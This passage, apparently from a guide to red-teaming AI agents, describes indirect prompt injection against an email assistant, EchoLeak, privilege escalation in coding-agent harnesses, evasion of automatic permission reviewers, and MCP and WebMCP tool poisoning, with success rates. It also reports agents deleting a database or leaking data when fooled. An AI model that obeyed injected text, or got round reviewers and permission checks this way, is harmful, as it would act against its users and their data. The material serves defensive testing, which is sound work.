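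### The attempts

The testers first ask the assistant to check for urgent mail in an inbox that contains a deadline notice and nothing hostile. If the assistant sometimes misses the notice, they need to know how often, or they may later blame an attack for an ordinary mistake.

They then add the hostile email and repeat the request. OWASP advises repeating each attack because a model can respond differently each time, and gives the example of an attack that first succeeds after 15 attempts. Even 15 failures are weak evidence that the attack never works, because an attack that works one time in 20 has about a 46 per cent chance of failing in all 15 independent attempts.

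After each attempt, the testers restore the mailbox and record the model version, the settings, the full input and every tool call. When an attack fails, they try to find out whether the model ignored it, a filter removed it or the harness blocked the action. They can then revise the attack or test another route to the same goal. Later in the exercise, software can produce and run many more variations than people could.

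This stage produces a complete log of attempts, including the failed ones. Without the failed attempts, the team cannot calculate a success rate or tell whether a later repair made any difference.

### Judging from logs and changed state

The assistant's final message is poor evidence of what it did. In the deadline attack, the summary looks normal because the attack worked. The testers therefore compare the mailbox before and after the attempt, look for messages on the test mail server and read the record of tool calls.

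These sources can differ. For example, the log may include a call from the model to mark the notice as read, while the mailbox is unchanged because the harness blocked the call. That is a weakness in the model but not a successful attack on the product. If the notice is still unread but missing from the summary, the attacker has partly succeeded without changing anything in the mailbox.

The testers also try to trace each action back to the text that prompted it. OWASP recommends checking that logs allow this. If the log records the tool call but omits the emails in the model's input, the company could see that someone's notice had been marked as read but not why. The team can also check whether the company's security staff noticed the attack.

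At the end of this stage, the team has a verdict on each attempt and the evidence for it. If a person and an automated judge disagree, a second person should look at the logs.

### Severity and the report

OWASP suggests four levels of severity, from critical findings that need immediate attention to low ones that the company need only track, but leaves each organisation to set its own. The email team might rate some invented findings as follows:

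| Finding | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant send private messages to an outsider | Critical | Any stranger can try it, and the company can't get the data back |
| A hostile email makes the assistant hide a deadline notice | High | The user may suffer a serious loss and is unlikely to notice in time |
| The model tries to forward a message, but the harness blocks it | Medium | One control worked, but the attack would succeed if it failed |
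| The log omits the email that prompted an action | Low | This causes no harm by itself, but would slow down an investigation |

A hospital or law firm might well rate the second finding as critical. The success rate matters too, but an attack that rarely works can still be critical if the attacker can send thousands of emails.

For each finding, the report should include the test case, the evidence, the likely impact and a recommended fix. The team should tell the company about a critical finding immediately.

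### Repair and retest

The red team usually doesn't make the repairs. For the deadline attack, the company's developers could train or instruct the assistant to ignore commands in emails, but this would work only if the model recognised them. A more reliable change is to remove the assistant's permission to mark messages as read while it prepares a summary. The notice would then stay unread even if the attack fooled the model.

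The team repeats the original attack on the repaired assistant, then tries variations of it and other routes of attack. It also repeats the ordinary tasks, because a filter that removes every email containing an instruction would stop the attack but make the assistant useless. If the notice stays unread but is still missing from the summary, the team should record the repair as partial.

This stage produces the repair, a record of the retest and a permanent test that runs whenever the product changes. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual also pairs each confirmed attack with a rule for detecting it once the product is in use. The company should rerun the tests when it changes the model, even if its own code stays the same.

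### Testers without an invitation

An independent researcher who buys access to the same assistant has no signed authorisation. Many providers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a researcher may lose an account for running a useful test. Permission from one company does not extend to another company's services. The model developers let UK AISI turn off some of their safeguards, but GitHub, which hosted the targeted software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms.

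Since May 2022, US Department of Justice policy has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or dangerous advice.

Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for the research. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard promise of this kind for its clients to adopt. The promise protects researchers only when they test the systems of a company that has adopted it.

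A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It usually gives them permission to test, but only within its rules, which may exclude whole kinds of attack. Google's rules, for example, exclude jailbreaks. A researcher who finds the deadline attack should therefore check whether the programme covers attacks that hide emails as well as those that steal them.

The European Commission's first formal requests for information to AI providers include questions about how they allow independent external testing, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

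Researchers who find a flaw normally use coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish. With an agent, it may be unclear who should receive the report. The company that built the email assistant can remove a permission, but if the flaw is also in the model, the model's developer needs to know, and so may other companies that use the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports and a shared centre that would pass them to every affected developer.

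## How can an agent's permissions be turned against its user?

In the deadline attack, the email assistant never exceeds its permissions. The attacker only influences which permitted actions it takes.

### Where permissions live

A tool call can pass through up to four layers of permission before it has any effect:

- The service's credentials. The mail service issues the harness with an access token and accepts any request that the token covers.
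- The harness's rules. For each kind of tool call, the harness allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Many coding agents keep these rules in a settings file that the user can change.
- The sandbox. This limits which files and networks the agent's programs can reach, whatever the model requests. An assistant that runs no code may not have one.
- The user's approval. When a rule requires it, the user sees the proposed action and accepts or rejects it.

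In some products, a second model now reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen et al., 2026) describes how this automatic permission review works in three coding agents. Before an action runs, the reviewing model reads the proposed action and parts of the conversation. It approves actions that are low-risk or that the user clearly requested, and it blocks high-risk actions the user did not request.

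Apart from this last check, the layers establish whether the agent may do something, but not who wanted it done. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote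 the records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy found no good check to add. Refusing every name in the system directory would block people with legitimate access to files there, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added one. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

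Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and could not specify which it was using when it wrote a file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and each customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

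The stranger in the deadline attack is in the same position as Tymshare's customer. They can't access the user's mailbox, but they can request an action in an email to an assistant that has the user's authority to carry it out. The mail service receives a valid token, and the harness's rules allow the assistant to mark messages as read without the user's approval.

The assistant is harder to fix than the compiler. Separate pieces of the compiler's code wrote its statistics and its debugging output, so a programmer could give each piece the right authority. In the assistant, the user's request and the stranger's email reach the model in one stream of text, and the resulting tool call does not show which of them prompted it. Capabilities would still help with narrow requests. For example, the harness could give the assistant a read-only capability when the user asks for a summary. But if the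 user asks it to "deal with my inbox", the capability must also allow changes to the inbox, and the stranger can try to direct those changes.

Published attacks on permissions fall into five overlapping categories:

| Category | What the attacker must control | Boundary that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a permitted tool | Some text that the agent reads | The model's separation of data from instructions |
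| Permissions wider than the task needs | The same text, with more damage available | The credential or the harness's allow rule |
| A harmful chain of harmless calls | Text that the agent reads and, for theft, a place to receive the data | Checks that judge each call separately |
| Text that gains authority | Text that the agent later stores or passes on | The harness's labels for where text came from |
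| Approval without judgement | An action whose danger the approval request does not make clear | The user's approval |

### Misuse of a permitted tool

The deadline attack is one example of turning an agent's permissions against its user. The hostile text can come from an email, a web page or a tool's own description (known as tool poisoning). To test for this weakness, a tester lists the sources the agent reads and the tools that can change or send something, then tries combinations of the two. The target actions should include ones a user might plausibly want, because a tester who only tries to make the assistant email the whole mailbox to a stranger could miss that it will quietly mark a message as read.

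*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists data-stealing attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data left. The models could presumably still follow an attacker's instructions afterwards, so a tester should keep testing after the original attack fails.

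Some recent models resist these attacks well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with automatic permission review. Without the extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 per cent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review, in a version that OpenAI has since replaced. The attack texts were optimised against an older Claude model rather than any of the models tested, so an attacker who adapted them to a particular target might do better.

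### Permissions wider than the task needs

Broad permissions let a hijacker do more harm, and they also make an agent's ordinary mistakes more serious. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control, and an automatic reviewer stopped it.

Users often widen an agent's permissions themselves because they are tired of being asked for approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. By Anthropic's count, 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad. For example, a rule that permits a programming language lets the agent run anything that can be written in that language. A quarter of interactive sessions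 started with permission checks turned off.

Harness rules can also fail by restricting some tools but not others that can reach the same data. Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A rule stopped Antigravity's file-reading tools from opening a protected credentials file, but the agent got the contents through a tool that the rule did not cover.

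Permissions can become too broad without anyone changing them. Salesforce's agent could load images only from a list of approved sites, but the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers from Noma Security bought the domain and showed that a hostile message could make the agent send customer data to it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on outgoing links.

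Much of this testing doesn't require a model. A tester can check what each credential permits and who owns each approved destination. For each forbidden resource, the tester should check whether another tool can reach it.

### Harmless calls that do harm together

An agent can leak an invoice by finding it in the user's mailbox and then visiting a web page whose address contains the invoice's contents. The visit sends those contents to whoever runs the site. A harness that checks each call separately may allow both, because each can look harmless on its own.

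EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, discovered it (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private material and include some of that material in a request for an image, which the employee's browser made automatically. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

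Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and retrieved documents. The attack got past four safeguards: a classifier for injected prompts, a filter for outside links, a list of sites the page could load images from, and the references that tell users where an answer came from. The list of sites failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, explains that this service fetched the data on Copilot's behalf, so it was arguably a second confused deputy. Ravia reports a working demonstration but no success rate.

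Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft's notice of 11 June, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act and that nobody had exploited it. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, partly because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

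Aim Labs' accounts differ on whether organisations using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would presumably have blocked an attack email from outside, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with messages from customers.

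Similar flaws have appeared since. In May 2026, Willison described one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without approval. Opening such an email could load outside images and leak data, even though the message stayed in the user's inbox. The following month, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) disclosed another Copilot leak, which the company had again fixed without customers having to do anything. In Anthropic's Claude, a researcher extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a series of page visits, each of which the product's rules allowed. Anthropic then stopped the agent from following links on pages it had fetched.

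A tester can put a unique, harmless string in the test mailbox as a stand-in for private data, give the agent tasks with several steps, and search all outgoing traffic for the string. The search should cover images, links and web queries as well as emails, and look for shortened or encoded versions of the string.

### Text that gains authority

A harness often moves text around, such as when it hands part of a job to a subagent, which has its own conversation with a model, or saves a task for later. He et al. found that the harness can lose the record of where the text came from in the process. For example, the main agent might read a sentence in a file, where it counts as tool output, and pass it to a subagent, which receives it labelled as a message from the user. He et al. call this "instruction privilege escalation". It differs from the role confusion that Ye et al. studied, in which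 the model misjudges who wrote the text. Here the harness applies the wrong label, which the model may follow correctly.

Suppose the email assistant could schedule reminders. If it copied a sentence from a stranger's email into a reminder, the harness might deliver that sentence the next morning as though the user had typed it.

He and colleagues tested six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. They gave all six full access, which let tool calls run without review. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic permission review, so the team tested those three again with it switched on. In each test, the user asked the agent to set up and start a simple to-do application from files that the attacker controlled. Of the attacker's 13 possible objectives, four involved stealing data, three tampering with the system, four disrupting it or misusing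 its resources, and two gaining remote control. The harmful code was in plain text, so the models had a fair chance of recognising it.

The team first tried three existing types of attack, which leave the hostile instructions labelled as tool output. It allowed ten attempts per method. It then tried attacks that raised the text to the level of a user message or of the system's standing instructions. The table counts combinations of agent and objective, and counts the three ordinary methods separately:

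| Attack | Achieved with full access | Achieved under automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks in tool output | 16 of 234 | 0 of 117 |
| Text raised to user level | 78 of 78 | 39 of 39 |
| Text raised to system level, harmful behaviour stated openly | 46 of 78 | 9 of 39 |
| Text raised to system level, harmful behaviour kept in a separate file | 78 of 78 | 39 of 39 |

Fourteen of the 16 ordinary successes were on Gemini CLI. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi resisted every ordinary attack.

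The perfect scores for user-level text mean each attack worked at least once in up to ten attempts. Success per attempt ranged from 31.7 per cent for Claude Code with full access to 100 per cent for Codex. Most unsuccessful attempts failed before the text gained authority. Once it had authority, the attacks succeeded at least 86.7 per cent of the time on every agent. Claude Code was the only agent that never carried out harmful behaviour stated openly in its system-level instructions, but it did carry out such behaviour when it was in a separate file.

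In one test, Codex's reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but allowed it because the user seemed to have approved it explicitly. In another, a Claude Code subagent deleted a database and only then asked whether the user had intended this. Both responses would have been more reasonable if the instruction had really come from the user.

The comparison with ordinary attacks is somewhat uneven, because He and colleagues adjusted their own method for Claude Code, which was more likely to refuse the usual version, but do not describe adapting the older attacks in the same way. The attacker was also in a strong position, controlling the files that the user had asked the agent to set up, and running a stranger's code is risky even without an agent. Still, the flaw in the harnesses does not depend on that task. The team also achieved all 13 objectives in each of four further tests, which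 used saved goals or scheduled tasks instead of subagents.

These results are compatible with the Trajectory Labs tests, in which no attack on Claude succeeded. The two teams used different models and scenarios. Also, a reviewer that is good at spotting actions the user did not request can still fail when the harness gives it a false account of the request.

A tester can check for the problem with harmless text. They put a distinctive sentence in a file, ask for tasks that involve subagents, saved goals or schedules, and record exactly what the harness sends to each model. If the sentence arrives labelled as a user message, the harness has raised the sentence's authority. The developer could then store the original source with the text and show it to the reviewer.

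### Approvals that nobody can judge

When an agent asks permission before every risky action, users get used to saying yes. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of habit. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

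The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But the gap is large, and people missed far more than the reviewer did even early in a session.

For an agent that handles email, the wording of approval requests matters as well as their number. "Mark one message as read?" gives the user almost nothing to judge. A better request would name the message and show that an outside email prompted the action, although the harness may not have this information. A tester should try the product's real approval screen on people who don't know what the test is about, and place the dangerous request after a long run of ordinary ones. The tester should also compare what the screen displays with what the harness then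 does.

Automatic review has limits too. It allowed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, later got past it with a chain of ordinary-looking steps. Rehberger says this worked 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

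### When the user attacks the company's rules

A customer-service agent acts for a company, so its own user may be the attacker. For example, an airline's agent may be able to cancel any booking but be instructed not to cancel the cheapest tickets. The customer has no authority to break that rule, so they try to make the agent break it using the airline's authority.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, an automated attacker for this situation. One part identifies the company rules that block a request. Other parts plan a deception and decide which facts to leave out, and another talks to the agent. The team tested CRAFT in 20 airline and 30 retail scenarios adapted from an existing benchmark, running each four times. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

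When GPT-4o played both the attacker and the airline's agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0 per cent of runs, emotional pressure in 50.0 per cent, and a well-known general jailbreak in 35.0 per cent. A simulated customer who just made the forbidden request, without any strategy, succeeded in 42.5 per cent, more often than the jailbreak. A tester who relied on standard jailbreaks would therefore have underestimated the problem.

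The retail agents had to verify a customer's identity before taking sensitive actions. GPT-4o broke this rule in only 2.5 per cent of runs, against 31.7 per cent for Qwen2.5, an open model. The rule was simpler than the airline's, which may explain some of the difference between the two settings, but the tasks also differed.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences based on changing the agent's prompt. Repeating the relevant rules before each reply worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average when given four attempts per scenario. The models are now old, the scenarios are few and the attacker could read the full policy, so these rates may not apply to current products. The underlying weakness is that the rule existed only as text for the model to interpret. If the cancellation tool looked up the ticket type and refused to cancel the cheapest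 fares, a customer could still fool the model, but the tool would block the cancellation. A tester should check which company rules the tools enforce and which depend on the model.

### Taking permissions away

The usual remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its task requires. The email assistant could use a read-only token to prepare a summary and a separate token when the user wants to send a reply. For coding agents, Willison suggests that any credentials the agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. Least privilege is difficult to apply to agents because people value them partly for handling open-ended tasks, and nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions such a task needs.

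Willison proposes a simpler rule for preventing data theft: an agent's designer or user should remove at least one of three properties, which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He calls the three together the "lethal trifecta", and an attacker can exploit an agent that has them all to steal data. Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He adds that vendors cannot protect users who connect tools from different suppliers, since each tool may look safe while the combination has all three properties.

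Removing external communication is often the easiest option. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released for ChatGPT in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile instructions can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the mode removes some functionality and is for people at elevated risk. Willison infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

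The trifecta does not cover the deadline attack, because no data leaves the mailbox. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader in this respect and recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval. Marking a message as read changes something, so an assistant that reads strangers' emails in a private mailbox should not be able to mark them as read unsupervised.

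Meta works through the choices for a similar email assistant:

- It could read mail only from trusted senders. This would keep most hostile emails out, but the user would get no help with messages from new customers. A trusted sender whose account had been hijacked could still attack.
- It could work without real private data, for instance in a test environment. This is safe but no use to someone who wants help with their own inbox.
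- It could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This keeps most of the assistant's usefulness, at the price of more interruptions.

Interruptions slow users down. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic review complete about 25 per cent more code changes than those who don't, although the users who adopted it may already have been more productive. Approval is also the weakest part of the rule, because few of Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background. It says the rule supplements least privilege and does not cover some harms, such as misinformation in the agent's answers.

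The company could follow both design rules by letting the email assistant's summarising session read the whole inbox but not send or change anything. A reply would need a new session containing only the message the user had chosen, and the user would confirm the recipient and text. The user would then have to tidy the inbox by hand, and could no longer ask the assistant to find last month's invoices and forward them to an accountant in one step.

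## How can the tools themselves carry the attack?

Splitting the email assistant into separate sessions limits what a hostile email can do, but the model also reads other outside text. Suppose the company connects the assistant to another firm's currency converter so it can total foreign invoices. That firm writes the converter's description, and the harness puts it in the model's prompt before the user asks for anything.

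### What the model reads about a tool

A tool's definition consists mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, the values the model must supply when it calls the tool. The definition of a currency converter might list an amount and two currencies, each with a short explanation. The model doesn't normally see the tool's code, so it relies on the definition to decide when and how to use the tool.

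Because the prompt usually includes the definitions of all connected tools, a tool's description can influence the model even if the agent never calls that tool. If the converter's description includes a sentence about how to send emails, that sentence is in the prompt whenever the user asks for a reply.

Models also need to follow tool descriptions to use tools well. For example, an honest supplier may write that the model must look up a customer's number before using the billing tool. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for hostile tool descriptions, found that attack texts written for tool results worked far less often when placed in descriptions. Testers therefore need separate attacks for descriptions, since reusing the ones from hostile emails could make the assistant look safer than it is.

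### An MCP connection, step by step

*ChainWatch* (2026) describes the three parts of an MCP connection. The host is the application the user sees, the client is the part of the host that manages connections, and the server offers the tools. The host and client belong to the harness. The server may run on the user's computer or the supplier's. The steps below follow the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and each relies on some form of trust.

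1. The company adds the converter's server to the assistant's settings. It trusts that the supplier is honest and that nobody has tampered with the server.
2. The client asks the server for its tools, and the server returns their definitions. The client has only the supplier's word that these match what the code does.
3. The harness adds the definitions to the prompt, trusting that each one describes only its own tool.
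4. The model requests a tool call. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person can see the call's inputs and refuse it. If the client does ask, the company trusts that the screen shows enough to judge the request.
5. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool. Servers must check their inputs, but the client can't verify that they do.
6. The server returns a result, which the harness adds to the prompt. Hostile text here is an ordinary indirect prompt injection.
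7. The server may later change its tools. It should notify clients that have asked for such notices, but a dishonest supplier could simply not send one.

MCP does not require anyone to log tool calls, according to *ChainWatch*, so an investigator may later find no record of these steps.

### Invariant Labs' demonstration

Invariant Labs, which developed security tools for agents, introduced the term "tool poisoning attack" in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. It reported two experiments with Cursor, a coding agent.

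In one attack, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers and put hostile instructions in the tool's description. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor read private files, including keys for logging in to other computers, and passed their contents to the tool. Cursor asked the user for approval, but the dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see that it contained a key.

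In the other experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server with a tool for sending email. The malicious tool's description changed how the model used the trusted one, and Cursor sent every email to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require Cursor to call the malicious tool, so a user who checked which tools had run might have seen only the trusted one.

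Invariant Labs also warned of a "rug pull", in which a server shows a harmless description until the user approves it, then substitutes a hostile one. It did not report an experiment on this. Its post shows that the other two attacks were possible in a popular product, but gives no success rates.

### Four different problems

Software flaws in honest tools are a separate problem from these attacks:

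| Problem | Example with the email assistant | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned description | The converter's description makes the assistant send it private emails | Reading the full definition before approving the tool |
| A change after approval | The converter is harmless for a month, then its description changes | Comparing each new definition with the approved one |
| Interference with another tool | The converter's description makes the assistant copy a stranger into replies | Testing the tools together |
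| An ordinary software flaw | A tool for saving attachments can be made to overwrite files outside its folder | Testing the tool's code with harmful inputs |

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also separates software flaws from poisoned tools, but traces both to weak checks on the data that passes through MCP's tool interfaces.

The attackers differ too. Only a dishonest supplier, or someone who has taken over an honest supplier's server, can poison a description, change it later or interfere with another tool. A stranger may be able to exploit a flaw in an honest supplier's tool just by influencing what the model sends to it, perhaps through an email. The repairs also differ. A developer can correct the faulty attachment tool, but a poisoned converter is working as its supplier intended, so the company has to remove it or limit what it can receive.

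### What has changed since April 2025

MCP had introduced hints about tools' behaviour a few days before Invariant Labs' post. A supplier can use them to state whether a tool only reads data, whether it might destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the supplier gives no hints, clients should assume the riskier answer to each question.

A dishonest supplier can lie in these hints, so clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged in March that most clients treated installation as a sign of trust, and that none showed the hints in approval requests. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex's command-line version uses the hints to decide when to ask for approval. A server that falsely labelled a destructive tool as read-only might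 therefore avoid an approval request.

The safety principles in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 called for hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, according to the project's March post.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of July 2026 tightened the rules for authorisation and removed sessions, so each request is now independent. Under the new rules, a server must not offer different tools on different connections or change its tool list as a side effect of another request. It may still change the list over time, and a malicious server can ignore the rules.

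Invariant Labs proposed that clients store a digital fingerprint of each approved tool definition and check it before running the tool. *ChainWatch* notes that clients still have no built-in way to detect a change, so each developer has to add one. This check would not catch a description that was malicious from the start.

### How often do poisoned tools work?

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tests whether protection comes from the model or from the framework, the ready-made software developers use to build a harness. The study ran 18 models through 45 attack scenarios, in 11 frameworks and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 produced a usable result.

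In each test, the user gave the agent an ordinary task. The agent had access to a malicious server and a benign one with tools for handling files and web requests. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a web server to act as the attacker's. They counted a combination as vulnerable if the agent issued a tool call that served the attack, or if the attacker's web server received a request.

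By that measure, 2,113 combinations, or 22.9 per cent, were vulnerable. The evidence varied in strength:

- In 255 cases, the attacker's web server received the secret.
- In 487 cases, it received a request without the secret.
- In the remaining 1,371 cases, the agent issued a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the web server.

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in only 2.8 per cent of the usable combinations. That figure probably understates the danger, because 1,067 of the calls in the last group went to the malicious server's own tools, which recorded them but forwarded nothing. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the calls contained.

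The choice of model mattered most. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4 per cent. Newer models weren't always safer. Mistral Large 3, for example, did worse than its predecessor. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the attack as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. All the models faced the same scenarios, which came from published techniques, so a low rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks.

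Nine of the 12 configurations had average attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. None deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6 per cent, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. AG2 scored 4.6 per cent because the part that runs tools rarely completed the outgoing call. Shaikh and Montaruli do not consider this a dependable defence. Some effects of the framework do not show up in the averages. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations.

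Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that checks for suspicious text when a tool is first connected. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of which legitimately mentioned another tool. It missed some attacks because their hostile text was in the tool's result, which the scanner did not check.

The pair sent five reports about these and related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server that its documentation describes as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took a similar position but agreed to clarify its documentation.

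The vendors have a point when the server runs on the user's computer, because a malicious program there may be able to read private files without the model's help. Their argument is weaker when the supplier runs the server, because the server then receives only what the agent sends, and a poisoned description can make the agent send much more than the task requires.

### Tools that appear on a web page

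WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent visiting the page. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. The script can add or replace tools while the agent is working.

The team tested ten attack conditions on three models and four tasks: searching a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing a purchase and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker. The table gives success rates for each model, and how often the agents still completed the user's task:

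| Attack condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a real tool during the session | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Take a real tool's name before it loads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Misleading text in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| Name or replacement attack plus misleading description | 78% | 35% | 70% | 85% |
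| Extra tool with neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Extra tool with a plausible business name | 55% | 50% | 12% | 83% |
| False claim that policy requires the tool | 18% | 0% | 32% | 65% |
| False read-only label | 10% | 8% | 0% | 83% |
| False claim that another tool depends on it | 8% | 30% | 0% | 82% |

A better model offers little protection when the attacker replaces a tool, because the model calls the tool by its correct name and the attacker's version runs. In a follow-up, replacement worked only if it happened before the agent started. Replacing a tool usually broke the task, which might alert the user, but a more careful attacker could return believable results. Misleading tool descriptions succeeded less often but usually didn't disrupt the task. The experiments did not test whether users would notice the attacks.

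Some of the smaller effects are hard to interpret. The effect of a false read-only label averaged 6 per cent in the main tests but 87 per cent in a follow-up with a different tool name, so it seems to depend heavily on the rest of the tool's definition.

Lee and colleagues then tried two defences outside the model. One rejected any new tool that had the same name as an existing tool but came from a different source. The other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. Between them, the defences reduced attack success to zero in the five main conditions (the first five in the table). The agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. The team ran these tests on a substitute for Chrome's WebMCP software and did not report attacks designed to get around the defences.

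### Honest tools with ordinary flaws

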